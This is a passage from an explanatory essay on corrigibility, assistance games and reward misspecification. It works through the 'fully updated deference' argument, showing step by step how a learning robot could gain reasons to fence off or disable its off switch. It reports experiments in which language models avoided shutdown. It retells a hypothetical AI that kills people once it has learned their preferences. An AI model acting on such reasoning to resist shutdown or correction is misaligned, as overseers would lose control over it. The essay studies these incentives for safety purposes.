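The test cannot detect one missing feature out of ten in this setup. Each action is a point in feature space, and it can be the best choice for some weights only if it is a corner of the shape that the points enclose. Ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners, so some set of weights explains every order and the robot always passes. A robot that uses nine features to choose among ten sandwiches could pass in the same way, even if the missing feature were whether a sandwich contains nuts. The first ten orders also cannot reveal a feature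 that only starts to matter with the eleventh.

The test also relies on a special property of maximum likelihood. A robot that uses the posterior mean may ignore its first order because of a strong prior, even when it has all the right features. Milli and colleagues write that it is unclear what simple check would work for that robot.

They also propose policy mixing, in which the robot follows the order at step n with probability cₙ and otherwise acts on its own estimate. The designer makes cₙ shrink to zero, so the robot still reaches the maximum advantage if its model is right. A burn-in period without the test is a special case, with cₙ equal to 1 for the first few steps and 0 afterwards. Mixing doesn't detect missing features, but it reduces the damage they cause early on and gives people time to notice the problem. The losses return as cₙ approaches zero. Because the designer sets the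 schedule in advance, the robot's obedience shrinks at the same rate however well its model fits the human's orders.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops the idea of checking for inadequate features. Its robot arm estimates how well its hypotheses can explain each demonstration or push from a person, and uses that estimate to decide how to learn from the person's input. The paper argues that tracking uncertainty over the hypotheses is not enough, because the robot still assumes that one of them is correct.

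### Richer tasks and real people

The simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* involve isolated choices and artificial humans. Later experiments test parts of its account in more realistic settings, but none of those described below measures whether a robot becomes less obedient as it learns a real person's preferences.

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, studied agents that receive suggestions during longer simulated tasks. In Tag, the agent chases a moving target that it usually can't see. In RockSample, it explores a grid and decides which rocks to sample. The suggester is noisily rational, with a skill parameter that works like Ramachandran and Amir's α. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with skill 1 recommends the best one 67% of the time, and one with skill 5 almost always does. The agent knows the reward but is unsure about the state of the world,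 so these experiments test how it should weigh advice rather than how it learns preferences.

| Average reward per trial | Tag, skill 1 | Tag, skill 5 | RockSample, skill 1 | RockSample, skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Follows every suggestion | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Treats them as evidence, assumes skill 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
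| Treats them as evidence, assumes skill 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Learns the suggester's skill | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Blind obedience works well with a skilled suggester and badly with a poor one. Treating suggestions as evidence helps in most cases, but in RockSample an agent that overrates a poor suggester does worse than one that gets no suggestions. Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in the posterior-mean robot when it has the wrong β. An agent that learns the suggester's skill does about as well as one that knew it from the start.

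In another version of Tag, the agent has to ask for suggestions and stand still while it does. When the suggestions are random, an agent that assumes the suggester has skill 5 asks 21.6 times per trial, while one that learns the suggester's skill soon stops asking and averages 0.33 times. A third agent assumes that the skill may change at any time, so it never settles on an estimate and asks 5.75 times per trial. This lowers its reward to −12.6, compared with −11.3 for the agent that stops asking. But the third agent adapts faster when the skill does change.

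A robot may also have reasons to disobey that are unrelated to learned preferences. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model an assistant like a guide dog, which can see hazards that its handler cannot. The best assistant in their model refuses harmful orders and obeys the ones that reach the goal. Its grounds for refusing come from what it can see, so they don't grow as it learns what the handler likes. But the model rewards the assistant for each harm it prevents, so the assistant can prefer to stay in what they call a safety trap, where it keeps refusing harmful orders and the handler never reaches the goal.

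*When Robots Say No* (2025) reports simulation results for refusals of this kind. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%, and a simple rule for refusing risky commands cut this to 25.8%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 0.5% but refused about 19 times per episode, and 22% of its refusals were unjustified.

Experiments with people have mostly measured how well a robot learns or helps. In the study for *AssistanceZero*, 16 people built structures in the video game Minecraft, in some rounds with an assistant that could not see the goal. They built alongside the assistant instead of giving it orders, so the study does not measure obedience.

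*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies features that a robot knows about but that people have taught it poorly. For example, someone shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot compares how much each feature varies across her demonstrations with how much it would vary if she were controlling it carefully. It then names the doubtful feature and asks for more demonstrations.

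Twelve people taught a real robot arm in this way. When the robot named the feature, their extra demonstrations raised the quality of the behaviour it learned by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Extra demonstrations lowered it by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot perform the task. So extra feedback helped only when people knew what the robot was unsure about, and the gain was small. The robot always named the right feature, so the result shows the value of a correct question, not how often the robot would find one. Merker and colleagues also assume that the robot starts with a list of every feature that matters; a robot with no feature for nuts, for example, could not ask about them.

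## Why expecting to learn later can end deference now

The robots described so far stop deferring after feedback has narrowed their beliefs. An agent that can predict how much it will learn may stop sooner. While it is still very unsure what people want, it can compare shutting down now with staying on, learning what they want, and acting on that knowledge. If it expects staying on to be better, it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

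Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned all it can about its goal has no more reason to defer, and an agent that expects to reach that point can plan for it. The argument comes from an online reference article, Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Scott Alexander retells it in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He describes the article as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) response to Russell's research group. MIRI is the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*.

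### Three possible goals and an off switch

Arbital considers an agent that gives each of three reward functions a one-third probability of being the true one. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The agent also believes that people know, at least in practice, which function is right, and that whichever it is, they would do fairly well by it if left to themselves.

Suppose a family puts a robot in charge of an empty field. They want a meadow, a football pitch or an orchard, and the robot doesn't know which. After a few hints, it favours the meadow and starts sowing wildflowers. The family runs for the off switch. The robot infers that they don't want a meadow, so it now gives the pitch and the orchard a 50% chance each.

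Suppose the best possible use of the field is worth 1. If the robot chooses between a pitch and an orchard at random, it earns 0.9 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, because the family then has to dig everything up, so it earns 0.2 on average. A cramped pitch with a row of apple trees is worth 0.4 whichever the family wants. If the robot lets the family switch it off, they will do the work themselves, less skilfully but to the right plan, which is worth 0.6. This is the highest of the three values, so the robot lets them switch it off.

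In general, the agent prefers shutdown to a compromise when

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃)

Here U₂ and U₃ are the two remaining reward functions, c is the best compromise between them, and h₂ and h₃ are the outcomes people would bring about if U₂ or U₃, respectively, were the true reward function. The agent may defer even if people are much worse than it is at getting results, and even if they want something slightly different from what either function rewards, because they pursue one goal instead of compromising between two.

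The condition fails when goals are easy to combine. If the only candidate goals are making paperclips and making staples, an agent that fills half the universe with each will probably do better on average than people would. A wider range of candidates makes a good compromise harder to find. In Astral Codex Ten's version, people need to achieve about half of what is possible to beat a compromise between two unrelated goals, but only a tiny fraction to beat one between a million. By this reasoning, a very uncertain agent should be very willing to shut down.

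### The sixth option

So far the agent has had five policies to choose from: pursue one of the three functions, compromise, or shut down. Arbital adds a sixth, which is to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible about the true function, and then optimise the result. Under this policy, the robot puts a fence around its off switch, watches what the children play and what fruit the family buys, works out which they want, and builds it.

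| Robot's policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick the pitch or the orchard at random | 0.2 |
| Compromise | 0.4 |
| Let the family switch it off | 0.6 |
| Prevent that, learn what they want, then build it | 0.9 |

A longer list of candidate goals no longer protects the family. It makes compromises among them worse, but a robot that can identify the right goal doesn't need to compromise.

The sixth option rests on the same reasoning that made Rob consult Alice about the hotel. Free information never lowers expected reward, so an agent should want to learn before it acts. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn only by letting the human decide, but with the sixth option it learns more by stopping her. Exceptions to the principle weaken both arguments. Neth points out that an agent may rationally turn down free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case or is not certain it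 will update its beliefs correctly. Such an agent might pass up the sixth option, but it might also see no point in consulting anyone.

The robot defers again only if the value of the sixth option falls below 0.6. If the robot might fail to identify the right goal, and would then have to build the compromise, it defers only if its chance of success is below 40%. If each year of study subtracted 5% of the final value, the robot would defer once it expected to need eight years. A struggle over the switch would make the robot defer only if the damage were worth more than 0.3. Arbital notes that an agent may not resist if it would lose more in the conflict than it stands to gain.

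The robot doesn't need to be sure that resisting will work. If failure only means the family switches it off anyway, the robot loses nothing by trying, even with a 1% chance of success. If a failed attempt ruins the field and leaves everyone with 0, the robot should try only if its chance of success is above two thirds. More capable agents will tend to learn faster and lose less by resisting, so these obstacles matter least for the agents that people would most want to be able to stop.

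### Acting on knowledge it does not have yet

Knowledge that the robot expects to gain later can affect what it does today. A consistent Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because if it knew that it would come to believe in the orchard, it would believe in the orchard already. But it can expect to become better informed without knowing what it will learn. The robot has no idea whether it will end up building a pitch or an orchard, yet it can predict that it will do better than the family would either way.

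This gives the robot a reason to disable its off switch before anyone tries to use it. Suppose the robot needs a month to learn what the family wants, and there is a 20% chance they will switch it off during that month for a reason unrelated to the field, such as noise. If it leaves the switch working, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If it disables the switch on the first day, it can expect 0.9. The gain is only 0.06, so a small penalty for tampering would cancel it, but the robot has this incentive even when it is most uncertain about what the family wants.

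*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent uses backward induction, which means it predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses those predictions to value its options now. He proves that the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it predicts will happen without one, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it predicts will happen after one.

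If the robot predicts that it would build the compromise, it compares 0.4 with 0.6 and presses its own off switch. If it predicts that it would learn first, it compares 0.9 with 0.6 and guards the switch. Its belief about what the family wants is the same in both cases.

Thornley also assumes that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button and cares only about what follows. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He also gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether someone has made a request. A robot in an assistance game treats a request as evidence about the reward, so it has no separate reason to comply. The family's robot would comply if it knew that their dislike of being overruled was strong enough, which here means greater than 0.3.

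The shutdown experiments that Thorstad reviews do not test whether trained systems reason in this way. In the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions also explained how to shut down. All these models had a task to finish but did not need to learn anyone's preferences, so their resistance is not evidence that a model would avoid shutdown in order to learn.

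### Asking permission to keep learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation in the conclusion of the off-switch paper. In their model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, they write, it might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

Suppose that in the original hotel booking, Alice judges hotels correctly 90% of the time. Booking outright is worth 10 and deferring to her is worth 15.4, so Rob defers if those are its only options. Now suppose Rob can also find out exactly what the hotel is worth to her by reading her old travel diaries. Reading them and then deciding without giving her a veto is worth 18, so Rob stops deferring while it is still as uncertain about the hotel as it was at the start. If Alice never made mistakes, deferring would also be worth 18, and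 Rob would gain nothing by taking away her veto.

Russell's reply to MIRI, which Astral Codex Ten published, relies on this case of a person who makes no mistakes. He applies the off-switch game to the sixth option itself, so the action under consideration is now "do nothing, keep observing". The robot can do this without asking, or it can announce the plan and let the person decide. Russell argues that it does best to announce the plan unless it is already certain what she will decide. She may object because, for example, the robot is using up something scarce or blocking a railway line.

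In the field, the robot would tell the family that it wants to study them for a month and then build what they want. If they still switched it off, it would conclude that the plan was not worth 0.9 after all. Arbital's agent takes the family's rush to the switch only as evidence against the meadow and doesn't consider that they might also object to what it would do next.

Russell's argument holds if the person is rational and the robot shares her reward function. It is weaker if she makes mistakes. For example, if the robot expects its plan to beat shutdown by 0.3 and β = 0.25, then under the break-even rule for a noisily rational human, it should let her decide only if the standard deviation of its belief about that advantage is above about 0.39. Below that, it expects her veto to do more harm than good.

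The argument can fail even for a perfectly rational person if her reward function differs from the agent's. In the off-switch game, the robot tries to maximise the human's own reward, so when a rational human refuses, she is right by the robot's standards too. Arbital's agent instead maximises whatever its prior and learning rule define as the goal, which only roughly matches what people pursue. A sensible refusal can then look like a mistake to the agent.

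Russell also objects that an agent of this kind starts from a weak prior and narrows it gradually, and that as long as it can still learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe. Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen while it is still far from certain, and that it can predict this and protect itself in advance. Both could be right about the same robot, which might refuse to plant any trees until it knows what the family wants and still stop them from switching it off. If it expects no one to switch it back on, shutdown is irreversible, so its habit of keeping options open gives it a reason to stay on.

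### When refusing shutdown would be correct

Suppose the family does want an orchard. The robot fends them off, studies them for a month, and plants a better orchard than they could have planted themselves. By their own standards, they end up with 0.9 instead of 0.6. If the agent's prior includes the true reward function and the agent learns correctly, people benefit from its refusal to defer to them. Defenders of assistance games can therefore argue that the problem is the prior, and that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. *Should Robots be Obedient?* made a similar case for robots that overrule bad orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers disagree about whether ignoring a shutdown command from someone likely to be mistaken is a feature or a bug.

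The defenders are right about the source of the problem, but their reply gives up most of what people wanted from deference. Designers want an off switch because they may have made a mistake, and the prior is one of the most likely places for one. Suppose there are old graves in the field and the family wants nobody to dig there. The robot's prior covers only meadows, pitches and orchards, so it interprets their panic as a dislike of wildflowers. It stops them from switching it off, decides to plant an orchard and starts digging.

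The designers can estimate how much to worry that the prior leaves out the truth. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.6 in every case, and the sixth option is worth 0.9 if the prior includes the truth and −10 if it doesn't. The designers should then want the robot to defer if they think there is more than about a 3% chance that the prior leaves out the truth. The robot cannot make this calculation for them, because it gives that case a probability of zero.

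Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People ask it to let them switch it off, promising that whatever they make afterwards will at least be the right colour. Instead, the AI asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about something people knew, but it no longer needed them once they had told it.

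Russell thinks such examples miss the point of his proposal. He says an AI could end up certain of something so terrible only if its designers gave it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has zero probability. He adds that a small error would do little harm. If the prior excludes the true reward function but includes one so close that maximising it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than they would be on their own.

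Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to get that close. He says MIRI believes that any rule people can currently state would leave the AI, once it had stopped looking for evidence, with an average reward function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected.

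Part of the disagreement is about what "close" means. Russell measures closeness by how well people fare when the AI maximises its own reward function, so a small error is harmless by definition. But a reward function can agree with a person's on almost every ordinary choice and still do badly on this measure. The sandwich robot's reward function covered price and taste but not nuts, so the robot would please its owner until it brought her the satay, which contains nuts.

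An agent can resist without expecting to learn its goal completely. In the field, a 40% chance of identifying the right goal was enough. This weakens a more modest defence of reward uncertainty, which is that learning may stay incomplete for as long as it matters. Human values are complicated, and an AI might need people's help to understand them for decades, while researchers could keep improving the prior. That is plausible, and it would make the approach useful as a stopgap.

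Yudkowsky concludes that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to switch off, but would not make the AI let people do so. If the designers had left out one line of code, the AI would not let them add it later. The incentives that make it resist being switched off would also make it resist changes to its prior.

### An agent that expects to be wrong

Designers might try to remove the sixth option by making the true goal impossible to learn from observation. Arbital rejects this because the agent defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects the true goal, in which case it can learn the goal by watching them.

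The designers believe that the agent will get the goal wrong even after it has seen all the evidence, and that people would do better without it. Arbital suggests looking for a way to give the agent the same belief about itself, so that it would treat an attempt to shut it down as evidence that its whole way of working out the goal is flawed. This is hard because agents normally use evidence to improve their beliefs and then trust the improved beliefs. If the agent sees someone reaching for the switch and learns from this that it has made a mistake, it will correct the mistake and carry on.

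The Arbital article compares the belief it is looking for to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. As soon as he decides to flee, he has reason to think he should have stayed, and vice versa. A corrigible agent would have to doubt every conclusion about its goal in the same way as soon as it reached it, and shutdown would be the only choice that avoided this problem. The article leaves open whether any decision theory produces reasoning that designers could use for this.

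Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, identifies the same requirement. An agent must continue to understand that it may be flawed as it learns more about the world and tries to fix flaws in its thinking. It would have to stay unsure of some of its own reasoning while routinely becoming confident about everything else. Gillen thinks a toy prior that never updates certain abstract beliefs is easy to write, but building one into a realistic general-purpose reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

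## How a belief can settle on the wrong reward

An ordinary Bayesian agent grows steadily surer of some hypothesis in its prior, even when every hypothesis in its prior is false. By contrast, Gillen's corrigible agent would keep doubting some of its own reasoning as it learned.

Suppose a kitchen robot suggests a curry every evening, and its owner approves 70% of the time. The robot starts out considering two reward functions equally likely. Under the first, curry is worth 0.4 to her and she should approve 60% of the time. Under the second, it is worth 2.2 and she should approve 90% of the time. These figures assume a noisily rational owner with skill 1. Neither function is correct, because she loves curry when her children are out and always refuses it when they are home, which is three evenings in ten. The robot has no feature for whether the children are home.

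Each approval multiplies the odds of the 90% hypothesis by 1.5, and each refusal multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 4. After 100 typical evenings, with 70 approvals and 30 refusals, the odds favour the 60% hypothesis by 4³⁰ ÷ 1.5⁷⁰, or about 540,000 to 1. If stew is always worth 1 to her, the robot now makes stew every night, including the nights when she would have loved curry. It has no reason to ask, because no answer it considers likely would change its choice.

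### The least bad hypothesis

A posterior compares hypotheses only with each other. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so whatever the 90% hypothesis loses, the 60% hypothesis gains, however poorly it predicts. Statisticians measure how poorly a hypothesis predicts by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the logarithm of the true probability of an event divided by its predicted probability, averaged over what really happens. It is 0.022 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.154 for the 90% hypothesis. After n typical evenings,

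log of the odds = n × (0.154 − 0.022)

The difference in brackets stays the same, so the odds grow exponentially with n. A narrow posterior therefore shows that the robot has seen a lot of data, but not that any of its hypotheses is true.

The closest hypothesis by this measure is not always the closest in percentage points. If the owner approved 76% of the time, the robot would still settle on 60%, because her refusals would be so improbable under the 90% hypothesis.

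*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) traces the idea of this limit to a 1966 paper by Berk. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version for independent observations. If the truth lies outside the prior, the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided the prior gives enough weight to the hypotheses around it and the set of hypotheses is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that the usual condition on the prior is not enough by itself when the model is wrong.

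The shape of the posterior doesn't reveal a wrong model either. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved for a broad class of models that the posterior approaches a bell curve whether or not the model is right. The posterior's width can also be misleading, because a wrong model can misstate how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, as *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains. For example, the robot that received noisy readings of an action's value assumed a noise variance of 4, and after 60 readings its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the real noise variance is 16, the robot's estimate varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.48.

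Some false assumptions do no harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve to data can wrongly assume bell-curve noise and still find the right curve. A false assumption is dangerous when the best available hypothesis leads to the wrong action.

A prior that rules nothing out would avoid the problem in principle. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) compares such a prior to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

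### When the robot's actions produce the data

The curry example assumes that the robot sees the same kind of evidence whatever it believes. Usually its belief affects its actions, which affect what it sees. Dai and colleagues studied an agent that chooses between two actions and has two models of their rewards, both of which may be wrong. At each step it draws a model at random from its posterior and acts as if that model were true, a method called Thompson sampling.

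A hypothetical robot plays either news or jazz at breakfast and gets a noisy rating each time. It considers two models of the reward. Under model A, news is worth 5 and jazz 3. Under model B, news is worth 2 and jazz 4. In fact news is worth 4.5 and jazz 5. When the robot plays news, the ratings are closer to A's prediction, and news is the better choice under A. When it plays jazz, the ratings are closer to B's prediction, and jazz is the better choice under B. Dai and colleagues proved that in such a case the posterior settles on one of the two models, and that chance and the early history determine which. A robot that settles on A keeps playing news and never learns that its owner prefers jazz.

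If news were worth 3 and jazz 3.2, the best action under each model would instead produce ratings that are evidence against that model, so the posterior would swing between the models forever. The robot would stay uncertain despite unlimited data, but this wouldn't help its owner, because the robot would keep playing the worse option a fixed share of the time. With many models, Dai and colleagues expect beliefs to settle on one or a few of them more often than to keep moving.

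### A sign error and an off switch

A prior can also exclude the truth because of a programming mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, added such mistakes to the model from *Should Robots be Obedient?*. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.)

In Carey's game, a person orders one of two actions, and the robot then decides which to take. The safe action is worth 1. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. The robot has the correct prior over θ but assigns no probability to an error in the formula.

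A faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever she orders. In half of these cases θ is 1, and she loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, so the game isn't worth playing however she gives orders.

Suppose she also has an off switch that she can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before it does any damage. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it ignores the order. The order doesn't change its belief about θ either. By its formula, nobody would want a shutdown at either value of θ, so it can explain the order only as a slip, and slips are equally likely at both values. Learning more about θ will never reveal the mistake, because the mistake is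 in the formula.

The off-switch theorem does not cover this robot, because the theorem assumes that the robot's belief about the action's value is sound. Suppose the robot had given the correct formula even a 1% chance. If people choose at random on one order in a hundred, a single order for the safe action would raise that chance to about 50%. The risky action would then be worth about −11 on average, so the robot would obey.

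That seems to support Russell's view that the remedy is a broader prior. Carey replies that designers would need to make the system uncertain about everything that could matter, using approximations free of bugs and misunderstandings.

Carey therefore considers a robot whose designers hard-code it to shut down when told. The person can always order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot reaches the switch anyway. A working robot takes the safe action, worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, worth 0, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Without the hard-coding, the same orders would be worth −1.5.

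This protection fails if the robot can take a detour on which she has no chance to press the switch. The faulty robot takes the detour because any visit to the switch carries some risk of a shutdown, and this brings back the 5% chance of losing 50. Soares and colleagues had shown that a large reward for shutting down makes even working robots seek shutdown. A shutdown reward exactly equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on works if the detour reduces its total reward. If the detour increases that total even slightly, perhaps because the robot can reuse the parts of the switch, the robot takes it.

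Carey chose the 10% and the −50 to illustrate the problem, not to estimate how often designers make such mistakes. The games prove that a value-learning robot can fail in this way. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify and works even when the prior and the reward function contain large errors. Carey also recommends giving the robot some incentive to keep the module.

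### A test that passes the wrong robot

Carey also objects to the burn-in test, because it relies on the robot's own description of the orders it received.

Suppose a robot uses one label, "turn the valve", for both opening and closing a gas valve. Every evening its owner orders it to close the valve. The robot records this as an order to turn the valve, which is what its model predicted, so it passes the test perfectly. Once it acts alone, it opens the valve every evening. If it had instead confused shutting down with another action, it could pass the test and then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

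### Wrong ideas about what people could have chosen

A robot whose prior includes the true reward function can still learn a false one if it misunderstands how people choose. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks she compared both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

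They tested this in four simulated grids containing lava, where a simulated person demonstrated one route to a robot. They ran 24 cases for each kind of mistake. In the table, regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Robot's confidence | Average regret |
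|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | Usually too low | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | Mixed | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake, so in most cases the error did not change what the robot did. A few very bad cases account for the high average in the last row, where the worst case lost 24.7. In these cases the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad, while the robot assumes she could have taken any of several better ones. Her choice then looks like the worst option, and the robot concludes that she wants long routes through lava, when she wants the opposite. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, which makes this case rarer.

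In these simulations, assuming too many options tended to leave the robot underconfident, but the robot saw only one demonstration. Suppose the peanut shopper goes every week, still sees only the flashy pack, and buys it each time. If the robot thinks each purchase is nine times as likely from someone who likes flashy packaging as from someone who doesn't, five trips raise the odds that the shopper likes it from even to about 59,000 to 1.

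### How much error a learner can survive

Freedman and colleagues studied one kind of mistake in small simulations. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked in general which wrong assumptions about human choice a learner can survive, given unlimited data. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.)

They proved that a learner that assumes a noisily rational person can be wrong about her skill α and still learn to rank all ways of behaving correctly. If the learner instead assumes a perfectly rational person, any mistake in its assumptions about her can lead to a wrong ranking. Neither learner is guaranteed to learn even the best behaviour if it is wrong about what actions lead to or about the discount rate, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step it is delayed.

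A sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how large the error in the learned reward can be. The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the learned and true reward functions rank all behaviour identically. An arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate can produce an error of 0.5, which means that the two functions are nearly unrelated.

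Even a small error in the assumed discount rate can matter. For example, suppose a reward function adds 990 for entering the garden and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.99, the later penalty is worth 990 on entry, so the two amounts cancel, and a learner that assumes this rate cannot tell from behaviour whether the person's reward function includes them. If her rate is actually 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 on entry. A learner that has settled on the version with these amounts then wrongly concludes that she values each visit at 10. Larger amounts make this error larger, however close the two rates are.

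These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including peculiar ones like this. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of candidates might rule out these worst cases, but designers would have to be sure that the set still included the true reward function.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a milder result from a stronger assumption, that some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour. The learned reward function then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour would. The result covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the task, or who is noisier or more careful than the learner assumes. A wrong noise level still rescales the reward, which can affect when a robot asks, if the robot weighs the reward against a fixed penalty for interrupting. The result does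 not cover the peanut shopper if the reward function that best explains her purchases is far from her real one.

### Poor fit as a warning

A robot can discover that its best hypothesis is bad by comparing that hypothesis's predictions with the data. The odds of 540,000 to 1 can't show this, because they only compare hypotheses with each other. If the kitchen robot's owner approved curry 60% of the time, there would be about a 1 in 40 chance of 70 or more approvals in 100 evenings, and almost no chance of 700 or more in 1,000.

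*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, builds a check of this kind into the learning. The robot estimates the person's skill α together with her reward function, whereas a robot with a fixed α has to treat every push as evidence of a preference. If every reward function can explain her actions only as almost random, the robot that estimates α infers low skill under all of them, and its posterior stays close to the prior.

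When a person corrects the robot by pushing it, the robot compares her push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about in the same way. Someone who wants a cup closer to the table pushes straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways, she probably wants something else.

Twelve people corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup. In some tasks, the arm held the cup at the wrong angle and had no feature for the angle. An arm with a fixed α took people's attempts to straighten the cup as evidence about its height above the table, and people had to undo what the arm learned. The arm that estimated α did significantly better in these tasks, and people reported less unintended learning. When the arm had the relevant feature, the two versions performed about equally well.

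A robot that ignores a correction it cannot explain protects its belief, but the cup stays tilted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when confidence is low under every hypothesis, a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask, while an assistive robot might discard the correction and carry on. These responses have opposite effects on caution. Carey's faulty robot also discards an order it cannot explain, in its case the order to shut down. Treating unexplained input as noise is safe only if it is noise. The method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, but asking is the better response to both.

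Freedman and colleagues point out that the problem is easier when a person does something the robot's model treats as impossible. The robot can then detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe default.

### Errors that fit the data

The check fails when a false hypothesis predicts the person's behavior well. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to move the cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every hypothesis. From another, some routes happened to avoid a laptop, for which it did have a feature. Given one of those routes, the robot became confident that the person was protecting the laptop. The other routes did not avoid the laptop, so the robot's confidence dropped once it had seen all twelve.

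More features make such accidents more likely, because a richer set of hypotheses nearly always contains one that explains a given demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect that only many varied examples will expose the error, since a wrong hypothesis that fits one example is less likely to fit them all. But the examples have to differ in ways that separate the competing explanations. For example, the peanut shopper can buy the flashy pack for years without giving the robot any evidence that she has never seen the other one.

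A reward function that fits its training data well can also lead to worse results when a system optimises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of what people truly find acceptable and a spurious feature that their feedback happened to favour. Optimisation selects outputs with a high total score, including those that score well mainly on the spurious feature. The paper constructs an example with two possible outputs where the learned reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it makes people less likely to truly accept the result.

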